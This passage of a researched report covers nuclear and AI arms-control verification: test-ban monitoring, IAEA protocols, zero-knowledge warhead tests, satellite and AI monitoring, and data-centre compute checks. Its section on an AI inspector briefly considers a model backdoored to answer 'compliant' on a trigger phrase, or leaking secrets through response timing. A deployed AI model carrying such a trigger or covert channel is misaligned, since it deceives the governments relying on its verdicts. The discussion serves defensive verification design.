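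The Reagan administration preferred to measure at the test site. In its method, CORRTEX, technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Scientists can calculate the size of the explosion from that speed and the properties of the rock. They need to know the exact distance between the bomb and the cable, because an error of one metre can shift the result by 50 kilotons for a test near the limit.

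The two governments agreed on a joint trial in December 1987. They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and each side measured both explosions with its own equipment close to the bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, measuring from a great distance, had estimated 140 kilotons. American officials said the test was clearly legal, and the readings exceeded the limit by less than CORRTEX's stated error of 30 per cent. Earlier that year, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that well-calibrated seismology would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

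Preparing and holding the experiment took nine months, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 25 September 1990, two years after the second explosion and 16 years after the signing. Van der Vink and Paine attribute most of the delay to a dispute over whether to limit testing at all. President Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted a complete ban. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete ban, and arguing over how to verify the smaller treaty helped them delay one.

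Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned against testing, so his account is partisan, but other events support it. In May 1986 the council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The next year, members of Congress proposed 12 government stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from there.

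### Systems that took longer

The table compares these two cases with other systems. For INF, "full operation" means that inspectors had checked every declared missile site; for the threshold treaty, that the agreed measurement rules were in force; for Argentina and Brazil, that international inspectors had joined the national ones; and for the Additional Protocols, that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had reached its most complete finding about a country.

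| System | Signed | First on-site check | Full operation | Years from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | August 1988 | December 1990 | 16 |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | July 1988 | August 1988 | Under 1 |
| Argentine-Brazilian inspectorate | July 1991 | 1992 | March 1994 | 3 |
| Comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | None | Not yet | 30 so far |
| Additional Protocol, Bangladesh | March 2001 | Allowed from March 2001 | 2004 | 4 |
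| Additional Protocol, Morocco | September 2004 | Allowed from April 2011 | 2024 | 20 |

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, plans 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The stations pick up seismic waves, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. The CTBTO certifies each one after checking that it meets the technical requirements.

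| Date | Certified, out of 337 |
|---|---|
| End of 2002 | 47 |
| End of 2003 | 83 |
| September 2017 | 289 |
| March 2019 | 297 |
| December 2019 | 300 |

The CTBTO certified 36 facilities in 2003, according to its *International Monitoring System station certifications in 2003*. It then averaged about 15 a year until the count of 289 given in its *International Monitoring System* (2017). In the 27 months before it reached 300, it certified only 11, according to its *CTBT verification system hits 300 certified facilities!*.

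The last stations have been the slowest to complete. Of the 40 facilities without certification in March 2019, 25 were still at the planning stage, according to CTBTO's *International Monitoring System* (2019). Today about 90 per cent of the network is running. CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* reports that it detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, so the network was useful even while incomplete. On-site inspections, however, cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries, several of which have refused.

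The IAEA had to extend its inspections after the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared plants. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A country that accepts it can eventually receive the "broader conclusion", a finding that all its nuclear material is in peaceful use. The agency must first evaluate everything it knows about the country's nuclear activities, visit further sites where necessary and resolve every inconsistency. It reassesses the finding each year.

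The time between a country's protocol taking effect and its first broader conclusion varies widely. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* lists the dates on which the protocols took effect, and *The Safeguards Statement for 2004* names the 21 countries that had the broader conclusion for that year. Ecuador's protocol took effect in October 2001, and it had the conclusion by 2003. Japan, which has a large nuclear industry, waited at most about four years after its protocol took effect in December 1999. Bangladesh waited almost four years, receiving its first conclusion for 2004. Canada still had none more than four years after its protocol took effect. Morocco waited over 13 years, until the conclusion for 2024. According to the IAEA, 75 of the 137 countries with both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol had the conclusion for 2024.

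Argentina and Brazil built a joint inspectorate much faster. Both had enriched uranium at plants that were not under international inspection, and military governments had run both countries until the 1980s. Their civilian presidents visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to create a joint agency, and it began inspections in 1992. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. An agreement that brought in the IAEA took effect in March 1994. The new agency could borrow specialists from two established nuclear industries, and neither country had nuclear weapons to hide.

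No treaty has ever given inspectors the right to confirm that an object declared to be a nuclear warhead is one. American officials tested ways of verifying warhead dismantlement in 1967. In 1989 American scientists measured the radiation from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment for checking material from dismantled weapons, and Britain and Norway began joint exercises in 2007. The engineering is hard because a good measurement can reveal a warhead's design. Without a treaty, engineers also have no agreed standard for judging when the equipment is good enough.

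### Engineering, money, training and politics

Engineering caused little delay where inspectors could count large objects and measure them with simple tools, as at most INF sites. It caused more in the test-ban network, whose stations must work reliably for years in some of the most remote places. Workers installed a station in Guadeloupe in 2009, and the CTBTO was still planning to certify it in 2020, according to *CTBT International Monitoring System (IMS) Reaches the Milestone of 300 Certified Facilities*.

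A willing government can often overcome a shortage of money. France's Atomic Energy Commission paid for test-ban stations in Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia, and the CTBTO deducted the cost from France's later contributions. The Federation of American Scientists put the On-Site Inspection Agency's expected budget at over $120 million a year. The agency's immediate problem in the spring of 1988 was a shortage of staff, and many of them worked 60 to 70 hours a week.

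The inspected country needs training as well. *Evaluation of the Impact of the Model Additional Protocol on Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (Rockwood, 2018) surveyed 20 countries that had accepted the protocol. These countries had to change laws, find extra staff and explain the new rules to plant operators and research institutes, and most of this work came at the beginning. Almost all of them later had fewer IAEA visits than before, which partly offset the extra work.

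Political delays were often longer and had little to do with readiness. Sweden volunteered to test some of the protocol's measures before the protocol existed. It signed in 1998 and ratified in 2000, but could not apply the protocol until April 2004, when every other EU member had ratified. The United States also signed in 1998, but opposition in Congress and weak support within the Bush administration kept its protocol from taking effect until 2009, according to UNIDIR's *The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023).

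*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provide for verification. START scored 59, New START 57 and the INF Treaty 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers weapons that could also kill very large numbers of people, scored 19. The paper attributes the high scores to political symmetry, meaning that Washington and Moscow each had the motive and the strength to demand strict checks from the other. The scores depend on weights the team chose during a two-day research event, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom scores is large.

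Some of these delays can overlap. The On-Site Inspection Agency trained while the Senate was still debating the treaty, and would have lost months if it had waited for the vote. The threshold treaty put the steps in the worst order by delaying the calibration data until ratification.

Baker (2023) draws a similar lesson for AI in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. All the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, so Baker recommends building a limited system early, with legal powers that governments can extend quickly once they want to. The INF case supports only part of this argument, because earlier treaties relied on satellites and produced almost no experienced inspectors. The agency drew instead on skills the armed forces had built up for other reasons.

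### What is lost when inspections stop

Inspectors depend on an unbroken record of a country's nuclear material. If they lose access for long enough, they can no longer assume that the material is where they last recorded it. When they return, they have to find and measure it again, and they may never be able to reconstruct what happened while they were away.

This has happened in Iran, which stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA lost access to much of the remaining programme after Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. A year later inspectors had still been unable to verify it, and the agency could draw no conclusion about it for 2025, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). In February 2026 Iran told the agency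 that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). All verification in Iran stopped after new attacks began on 28 February, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026).

Rebuilding the record would be slow even with Iran's help. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, IAEA director general Yukiya Amano said it would take "years and years" to conclude that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful, Israel National News reported. At the time, the agency still had inspectors in the country and knew where the declared uranium was.

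Inspectorates also lose people. The break between START and New START lasted only 16 months, so many experienced inspectors were probably still in service when visits resumed. The current break began in March 2020, and anyone who has joined the American inspectorate since then has never inspected a Russian missile base under New START. Military officers also usually change posts every few years.

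The experience of 1988 suggests that the United States could train new teams within months if it still had enough Russian speakers and missile specialists. Practice inspections at American bases would help inspectors maintain their language skills and knowledge of procedures, but could not show new inspectors what a normal Russian base looks like or how Russian bases have changed since the last visit.

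## Inspecting without exposing secrets, and watching from afar with AI

An inspector who learns what a normal missile base looks like also learns something about how to attack it, so governments have argued for years over what foreign inspectors may see. Some technologies could shorten these arguments by limiting what an inspector learns during a visit, while others would replace the visit with satellites and AI.

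### Why a state may refuse to prove its innocence

Arms control agreements are rare, even though they would save both sides money they spend on arms races. A state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look wherever it liked, so fear of cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse this access because the rival would see too much.

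In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The watching state can attack, build up its own forces or offer a deal. Under a deal it makes concessions, and it withdraws them if it discovers cheating. In slightly simplified form, the deal deters cheating if

[*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *W* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward for complying, *W* is how much better off the state would be with a new weapon than if it were punished, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The state loses the reward if its rival catches it, and also if it succeeds in arming, because everyone then knows about the weapon.

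Suppose *S* is 10, *W* is 40 and *k* is 1. If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitoring must catch at least 22 per cent of attempts, a minimum that Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. If the chance is 20 per cent, the requirement rises to 63 per cent.

Monitoring also has a maximum level, called the security requirement. Suppose that satellites alone catch 30 per cent of attempts, and that catching each further ten percentage points requires access that also reveals military information worth 2 units to the watching state in a conflict. If that state would break the deal to exploit information worth more than 8 units, monitoring can safely rise to 70 per cent, and a deal is possible at any level from 63 to 70 per cent. But if the inspected buildings also hold other secrets, so that each step reveals 4 units' worth, the safe maximum falls to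 50 per cent. That is below the 63 per cent minimum, so no level of inspection satisfies both governments.

Without this side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat. The two sides could increase access until the inspecting state was certain to detect cheating. Cheating would then leave a state no better off than having no deal, while keeping the deal would save both sides the cost of arming. The obstacle is a commitment problem, because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it sees.

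### Palaces, empty storerooms and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. One was Iraq's after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors searched the country for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

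Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspection would have prevented the war if it had not threatened Saddam. That is plausible but hard to prove. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspectors would have had to stay indefinitely.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction of such large ships. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain refused to admit them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. That would have given France, which was relying on Britain's promise of protection against Germany, reason to doubt the promise.

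Disputes over access can delay an agreement, as they did in the INF negotiations. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to only one production site. They also designed a sensor to detect banned missiles leaving the site without revealing the design of permitted ones. The two sides were still arguing about inspection after they had agreed on missile limits.

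Such arguments are slow partly because a government cannot fully explain why a building is off limits without revealing what is inside. The other side cannot tell a real secret from an excuse, so negotiators have to bargain site by site.

The fear of exposing secrets is sometimes an excuse. By the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence, according to Coe and Vaynman. The Americans had by then asked for less access, but new leaders in Moscow also saw the risk differently. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, puts more weight on such political changes, arguing that the uncertainty they create can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must be willing to make a deal before the problem of sharing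 information safely matters. Disputes over access are therefore a main cause of delay when both governments already want an agreement, but they explain less of the delay when one does not.

AI, like aircraft factories in the 1930s, is hard to inspect without exposing secrets because permitted and forbidden work can go on in the same place. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI verification. Transparency and security conflict most when a state cannot see enough from outside and inspectors must enter such places. A data centre can run a banned training job on the same chips that serve ordinary customers, and it may also hold company secrets and military work.

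### Covers and information barriers

The simplest way to protect secrets is *managed access*, in which the host admits inspectors but covers or closes off anything the agreement does not concern. Under New START, the host exposed the front end of a chosen missile with a cover over the warheads, and inspectors counted the bumps. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) recounts that Russian inspectors complained that the hard covers on American Trident II missiles might conceal more than eight warheads.

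Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile while the warheads are covered, but a treaty on dismantling warheads would also require them to confirm that the object going into the workshop was a real one. Radiation measurements could show this, but they could also reveal the warhead's design. An *information barrier* is a device that makes the secret measurement, analyses it internally and shows only an agreed answer, such as a green light for a pass and a red light for a failure.

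Both governments have to trust the box. The host must check that it does not leak secrets (certification), and the inspector must check that it really measures the object and does not simply turn on the green light (authentication). The host usually keeps the box before an inspection, so it has a chance to tamper with it. The more complicated the electronics are, the harder both checks become.

The two sides also have to choose what the box tests. It can check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The joint American, Russian and IAEA project of 1996 to 2002 took this approach. But a host that knows the thresholds also knows which fakes would pass. Alternatively, the box can compare the object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. This test is harder to fool, but the template contains the information that the host most wants to protect.

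### Comparing warheads without recording their design

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) proposed never recording the secret. It borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In their example, Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she chooses a large secret number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles. If the two buckets match in every pair, he can be fairly confident that the tenth pair matches too, since Alice could not have known which pair he would leave. She then empties one bag into each of the last two buckets, and Bob counts the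 totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob cannot work out what that number was.

The warhead test uses neutrons instead of marbles. A machine fires them through the object, and detectors behind it count those that get through. The pattern of counts depends on the object's shape and materials, so it is secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) describes a version in which the host secretly loads each detector beforehand with the "negative" of a real warhead's pattern. If the object matches that warhead, each detector should finish with the total that an unloaded detector would reach with nothing in the way.

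Suppose this total is 5,000 and a real warhead lets 3,000 neutrons through to one detector. The host loads that detector with 2,000. A fake containing less plutonium lets 3,400 through.

| Object tested | Detector prepared for | Loaded beforehand | Added in the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real warhead | Real warhead | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake | Real warhead | 2,000 | 3,400 | 5,400 |
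| Fake | Fake | 1,600 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| Real warhead | Fake | 1,600 | 3,000 | 4,600 |

A count of 5,000 varies randomly by about 71, so a difference of 400 stands out. When the test succeeds, the inspector sees only random counts around 5,000, which anyone could produce without a warhead.

The third row shows how a host could try to cheat by preparing detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host must present two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead that both sides accept as real. If the host has prepared one set for each, the inspector has a one-in-two chance of pairing them as the host hoped. The host's chance of going undetected for five rounds is about 3 per cent, which agrees with the 95 per cent confidence that Glaser (2015) gave for the same number of rounds in a talk at Los Alamos.

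In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) extended the calculation to larger groups. If the inspector tests nine objects against one reference warhead and has a 10 per cent chance of missing a mismatch, the host's best chance of cheating successfully is 19 per cent in one round and less than 4 per cent in two.

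They also built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Its detectors were tubes of gel containing droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. The tubes contain no electronics that the host could rig or the inspector could use to spy, and pressure removes the bubbles so the inspector can test the tubes again. The team used five-centimetre cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts. An arrangement identical to the reference gave only random variation, so it revealed nothing about the pattern. The test clearly detected three of four altered arrangements: one reversed, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing.

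The fourth, in which an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was less clear. A genuine object would produce a mismatch that large 1.3 per cent of the time, so a rule strict enough to reject this fake would also reject about that share of genuine warheads. Longer or repeated measurements would better distinguish the fake from a genuine warhead. The experiment used no nuclear material and only one neutron energy and one viewing angle, so it demonstrated the principle but left most of the engineering to do.

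Reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, identified other practical problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, point out that the test shows only that objects are alike, so if the reference is an empty container, a row of identical empty containers will pass. Inspectors might choose the reference from a deployed missile, where a fake is unlikely, but someone would then have to guard it between inspections. Each measurement could take tens of minutes to several hours. A failed test can also reveal secrets, because the counts no longer cancel out. If the object is slightly out of position, its edges appear in the result, and if the neutron machine fails to start, the inspector sees the whole negative.

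The method could shorten negotiations over which measurements inspectors may see, since inspectors could see every final count. It would also make certification easier. But it requires new negotiations over the reference warhead, the number of tests and what happens when a genuine warhead fails one. Engineers took about four years to get from the first proposal to tests on metal cubes. Tests with real warheads would need the cooperation of the weapons laboratories, and ideally of both countries.

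### An AI system as the inspector

Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party could in principle remove the conflict between transparency and security by seeing everything and reporting only whether the state was complying. In practice, either government might suspect the third party of bias, or fear that the other's spies had penetrated it, as reportedly happened to the UN teams in Iraq. Human inspectors would also remember any secrets they saw.

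Some AI researchers have suggested using an AI system instead, because its operators can erase it. The two governments would agree on a model and the question it must answer. Technicians would install it at the inspected site on a computer with no outside connection. The model would examine designs, production records and camera footage, and perhaps question staff. It would report "compliant" or "not compliant", and both sides would then watch technicians destroy the computer. No arms control treaty has used such an inspector, though engineers have proposed similar confidential checks for data centres.

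A series of one-word answers can reveal a lot, even though a single answer cannot contain a blueprint. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility among about a million. The governments would therefore have to fix which questions the inspecting side could ask and how often.

Agreeing on a model that both sides trust is the harder problem. The model would be an information barrier with far more complicated software than any earlier one. The host would worry that it could leak secrets covertly, for example by varying its response time. The inspecting state would worry that someone had trained it to answer "compliant" whenever a particular phrase appeared in the records. Testers who did not know the phrase could easily miss such a trigger.

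Random selection protects the warhead comparison because the host has to rig each detector separately, so an inspector can take some apart and use others. It does not protect against a hidden trigger in an AI model, because every copy would contain the same trigger. The governments could train the model together, with each watching the other's work, but they would have to share methods and computers, and each would still worry about what it had missed.

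Even an honest model depends on the evidence it receives. The host could give it forged records or replay old camera footage. A human inspector can ask to see the next room. An AI system would need cameras or robots with the same access, and some way to prove that their pictures were genuine.

Erasing the model also destroys the evidence behind its answer. A government accused of cheating would blame a malfunction, and its accuser would have no evidence to show its allies. The two sides could treat "not compliant" as grounds for a visit by human inspectors. They would still have to negotiate what the inspectors could see, but only for the sites in question.

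An AI inspector could save the time needed to recruit and train specialists, and it could make a host more willing to open sensitive buildings. But the governments would have to develop and test a model together. They might need to repeat much of that work whenever they replaced the model, because a new one could have new weaknesses.

### Satellites that the other side helps

Better remote sensing has made agreements possible before. Coe and Vaynman argue that a proposed freeze on missile numbers failed in 1964 and the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because satellites had improved in between. According to *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026), commercial satellites have since made large construction projects hard to hide even from private researchers, who found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021.

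Morić and Korda want to use this ability to replace the on-site inspections of New START, which expired in February 2026. Under their plan, the United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and help each other's satellites see. They call this help "cooperative technical means". On request, a government would open a silo door while a satellite passed overhead, or remove the cover from a missile so that the satellite could count its warheads. It would also paint identifying codes on bombers and mobile missile launchers.

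The AI would do the routine searching. Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A program would find the aircraft in radar images of each air base, sort them by type and count the nuclear bombers. When the sky was clear, the system would direct an optical satellite to read the painted codes, and analysts would compare them with the declared lists. At warhead storage sites, a program would compare successive radar images to find slight changes in the ground, such as tyre tracks, and alert analysts to unusual traffic. Morić and Korda suggest laying metal chains across the access roads, because a passing truck would move them enough for radar to detect.

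The plan has limits that better software would not remove. A satellite cannot tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy, so it can establish only the largest number of warheads that a missile might carry. Morić and Korda could not tell whether five round shapes in a commercial image of open submarine tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. A secret photograph that Trump published in 2019 showed that American government satellites could distinguish details of 10 centimetres or less, compared with about 30 for most high-resolution commercial images. Even so, a government could put an inflatable dummy in a silo or load a missile between satellite passes. To catch the loading, satellites would have to pass more often than every 12 hours, roughly the time needed to load a large Russian missile.

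Morić and Korda accept that satellites would at first detect small violations less reliably than inspectors. They expect the gap to narrow as analysts learn each site's normal routine. They also argue that inspections rarely uncover violations, and that refusing to explain something suspicious is a better sign of cheating. Iraq is a strong counterexample because it refused access when it had no weapons to hide.

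Watching from a distance can threaten a state's security too. Mobile missiles survive an attack by hiding, so Morić and Korda would let crews remove the missiles' markings when they go out on patrol. But more satellites and better AI might eventually track the launchers even on patrol. A government that depended on these missiles to deter a first strike would then have a reason to interfere with the monitoring.

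### The shortage of pictures to learn from

An image-recognition program usually learns from many examples that people have labelled. Few examples exist for most things that arms control covers. *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes a search for pictures of nuclear power plants, which are large and publicly listed. After removing blurred and poor images, the researchers had 202 pictures of 185 plants. Secret warhead stores are fewer and harder to identify, and pictures of proven violations are even rarer.

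Researchers can make artificial pictures to fill the gap. That project adapted AI image generators, while *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes pictures made with video-game software for a practice verification exercise. Artificial pictures can show a known type of building in different seasons and light. But an artificial picture of a hidden missile store shows only what the researchers think one would look like, and a government that wanted to cheat would try to build something different.

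Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists studies how biased training data might affect the interpretation of satellite images of nuclear forces. For example, a program trained mainly on American bases could mistake ordinary Chinese practice for something suspicious. Morić and Korda's data exchanges would help, because declarations of which aircraft were at which base would give analysts labelled examples and a way to check the program's counts. They would help less with secret sites, which states would not declare.

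### A hundred false alarms for five violations

Even a very accurate program produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose it monitors 10,000 sites, five of which contain violations, and that it flags 99 per cent of the sites with violations and clears 99 per cent of the rest. On average, it will flag about five sites with violations and about 100 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 21 is real.

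The program is still useful. If an analyst needs half an hour to examine a site, checking all 10,000 would take 5,000 hours, while checking the 105 flagged sites would take about 53. Clearing 99.9 per cent of innocent sites instead of 99 would cut the false alarms to about ten, whereas catching every violation would hardly change the ratio of false alarms to real ones.

A second check with the same accuracy would leave about five real alarms and one false one if its errors were independent of the first check's errors. Often they would not be, since an unusual roof that misleads the program in one image may mislead it again the next week. Analysts would learn to ignore that roof, and a government that knew this could hide something under it. If the errors were independent from week to week, weekly monitoring would produce more than 5,000 false alarms a year.

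Some alarms would remain unexplained after analysts had studied every available image. At New START's rate of 18 inspections a year, visiting all 105 flagged sites would take almost six years, and Morić and Korda's plan allows no on-site visits at first. Governments would have to settle doubts by asking for explanations or new overhead images. Coe and Vaynman warn that a high rate of false alarms makes a deal harder to sustain, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished even when it does.

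Monitoring from a distance would avoid having to negotiate access for inspectors, train them and transport them. Morić and Korda add that an informal arrangement would not need ratification, which delayed several of the treaties described earlier. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes an even quicker option called demonstrative verification. A state would make a commitment on its own and publish evidence that others could check with commercial satellites. This would require no negotiated inspections, but the state would choose what to commit to and which evidence to offer.

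Some of the time saved at the start would be lost later. Engineers would need to collect training images, and analysts would have to watch each site long enough to learn its normal routine, possibly through several seasons and military exercises. The governments would also need rules for responding to alarms. A satellite agreement could set a deadline for opening a suspicious building to view, as the Stockholm rules did for inspections, but negotiators would have to decide which buildings a government could refuse to open.

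## Verifying AI development: what must be built and how long each part takes

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show what its chips are doing. An agreement between the United States and China on AI development would therefore also need equipment and inspectors inside data centres. Engineers have designed much of this equipment on paper and begun to test parts of it.

### What an agreement would have to check

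Developers *train* an AI model by using thousands of chips to process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question, is called *inference*. Many proposed agreements limit training by capping the number of arithmetic operations it may use. In the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training and some kinds of AI research. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, that draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while two other proposals set the limit a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷.

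*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of checking such limits into two parts. For computing that a country declares, inspectors would confirm that the country produced its models and their outputs in the way it recorded, and that the models, data and code have the properties the agreement requires. To detect undeclared computing, they would account for all the working time of the chips in known data centres and look for chips hidden elsewhere.

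Hidden chips are harder to find in smaller groups. *How to Catch a GPU* measures a site's computing power by the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site equal to 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. If a government took trouble to conceal a site, inspectors could not rule out one equal to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

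The damage such a site could do depends on the treaty's limit. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass a limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days but need almost eight years to reach a limit of 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the higher limit in nine and a half months. A strict limit therefore requires a much more thorough search.

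Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Chips already sold are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It projects that further work will trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for.

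### From network tap to verdict

Suppose a country declares that one of its clusters ran only inference last month. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes how a rival could check this claim without seeing the customers' messages or the company's model. The design is a working draft, and engineers have tested only some of its parts.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking fingerprints of all the data that enter or leave a data centre. Its main instrument is a *network tap*, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. The host country would arrange its chips in groups of a few hundred, and everything entering or leaving a group would pass a tap. Customers' questions and the model's answers would pass the tap as part of one long stream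 of data. The tap would cut this stream into blocks and calculate a *hash* of each block, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single letter in a block would produce a different hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.

The tap sends the signed hashes to both countries. The host keeps the data and a log of which hashes belong to which job. It cannot secretly alter the data later, because the new version would not match the hash its rival already holds.

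The host must also check that the tap is not leaking secrets. To do this, the host recalculates every hash from its own copy of the data and confirms that the tap sent nothing else. Before the hashes leave the building, the host's equipment converts the light in the cable into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. The equipment also sends the hashes in batches so that their timing carries no message.

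Later, the inspecting country picks some of the hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. Each computer checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the question and the answer, and reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the same answer, a step called *recomputation*. The fast chips that rerun the model never receive the original answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy it. Each computer then checks that the job was inference and that the model was on the approved list.

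A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. If they disagree, the two countries investigate. If nothing is wrong, the countries learn little more than which hashes the computers checked. The host fails the test if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, either the host misdescribed the job or a machine made an error.

Recomputation is difficult because AI chips round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. The host therefore has to record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests they handled at once. Cankaya has used such records to reproduce exactly the arithmetic of a small model, Qwen3 4B.

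The number of checks can be small. If a share *p* of the host's records is false, the chance that *n* random checks will find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the inspecting country has a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that falsified 1 per cent of its records, whether the cluster handled a million jobs or a billion. If the host falsified only 0.1 per cent, the chance would fall to 26 per cent, and the inspecting country would need 3,000 checks to get back to 95 per cent. The two governments would have to decide how small a violation matters before they could set the number of checks.

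Zero-knowledge proofs, which inspired the warhead test described earlier, might eventually replace the sealed room. The host would publish a mathematical proof that the declared model had produced the answer. Cankaya cites a system that took one chip 803 seconds to prove a single run of a medium-sized model on a text of about 1,500 words. At that speed, 300 proofs would take the chip 67 hours, which is acceptable for occasional checks. But the leading models are far larger, and current proofs do not exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips.

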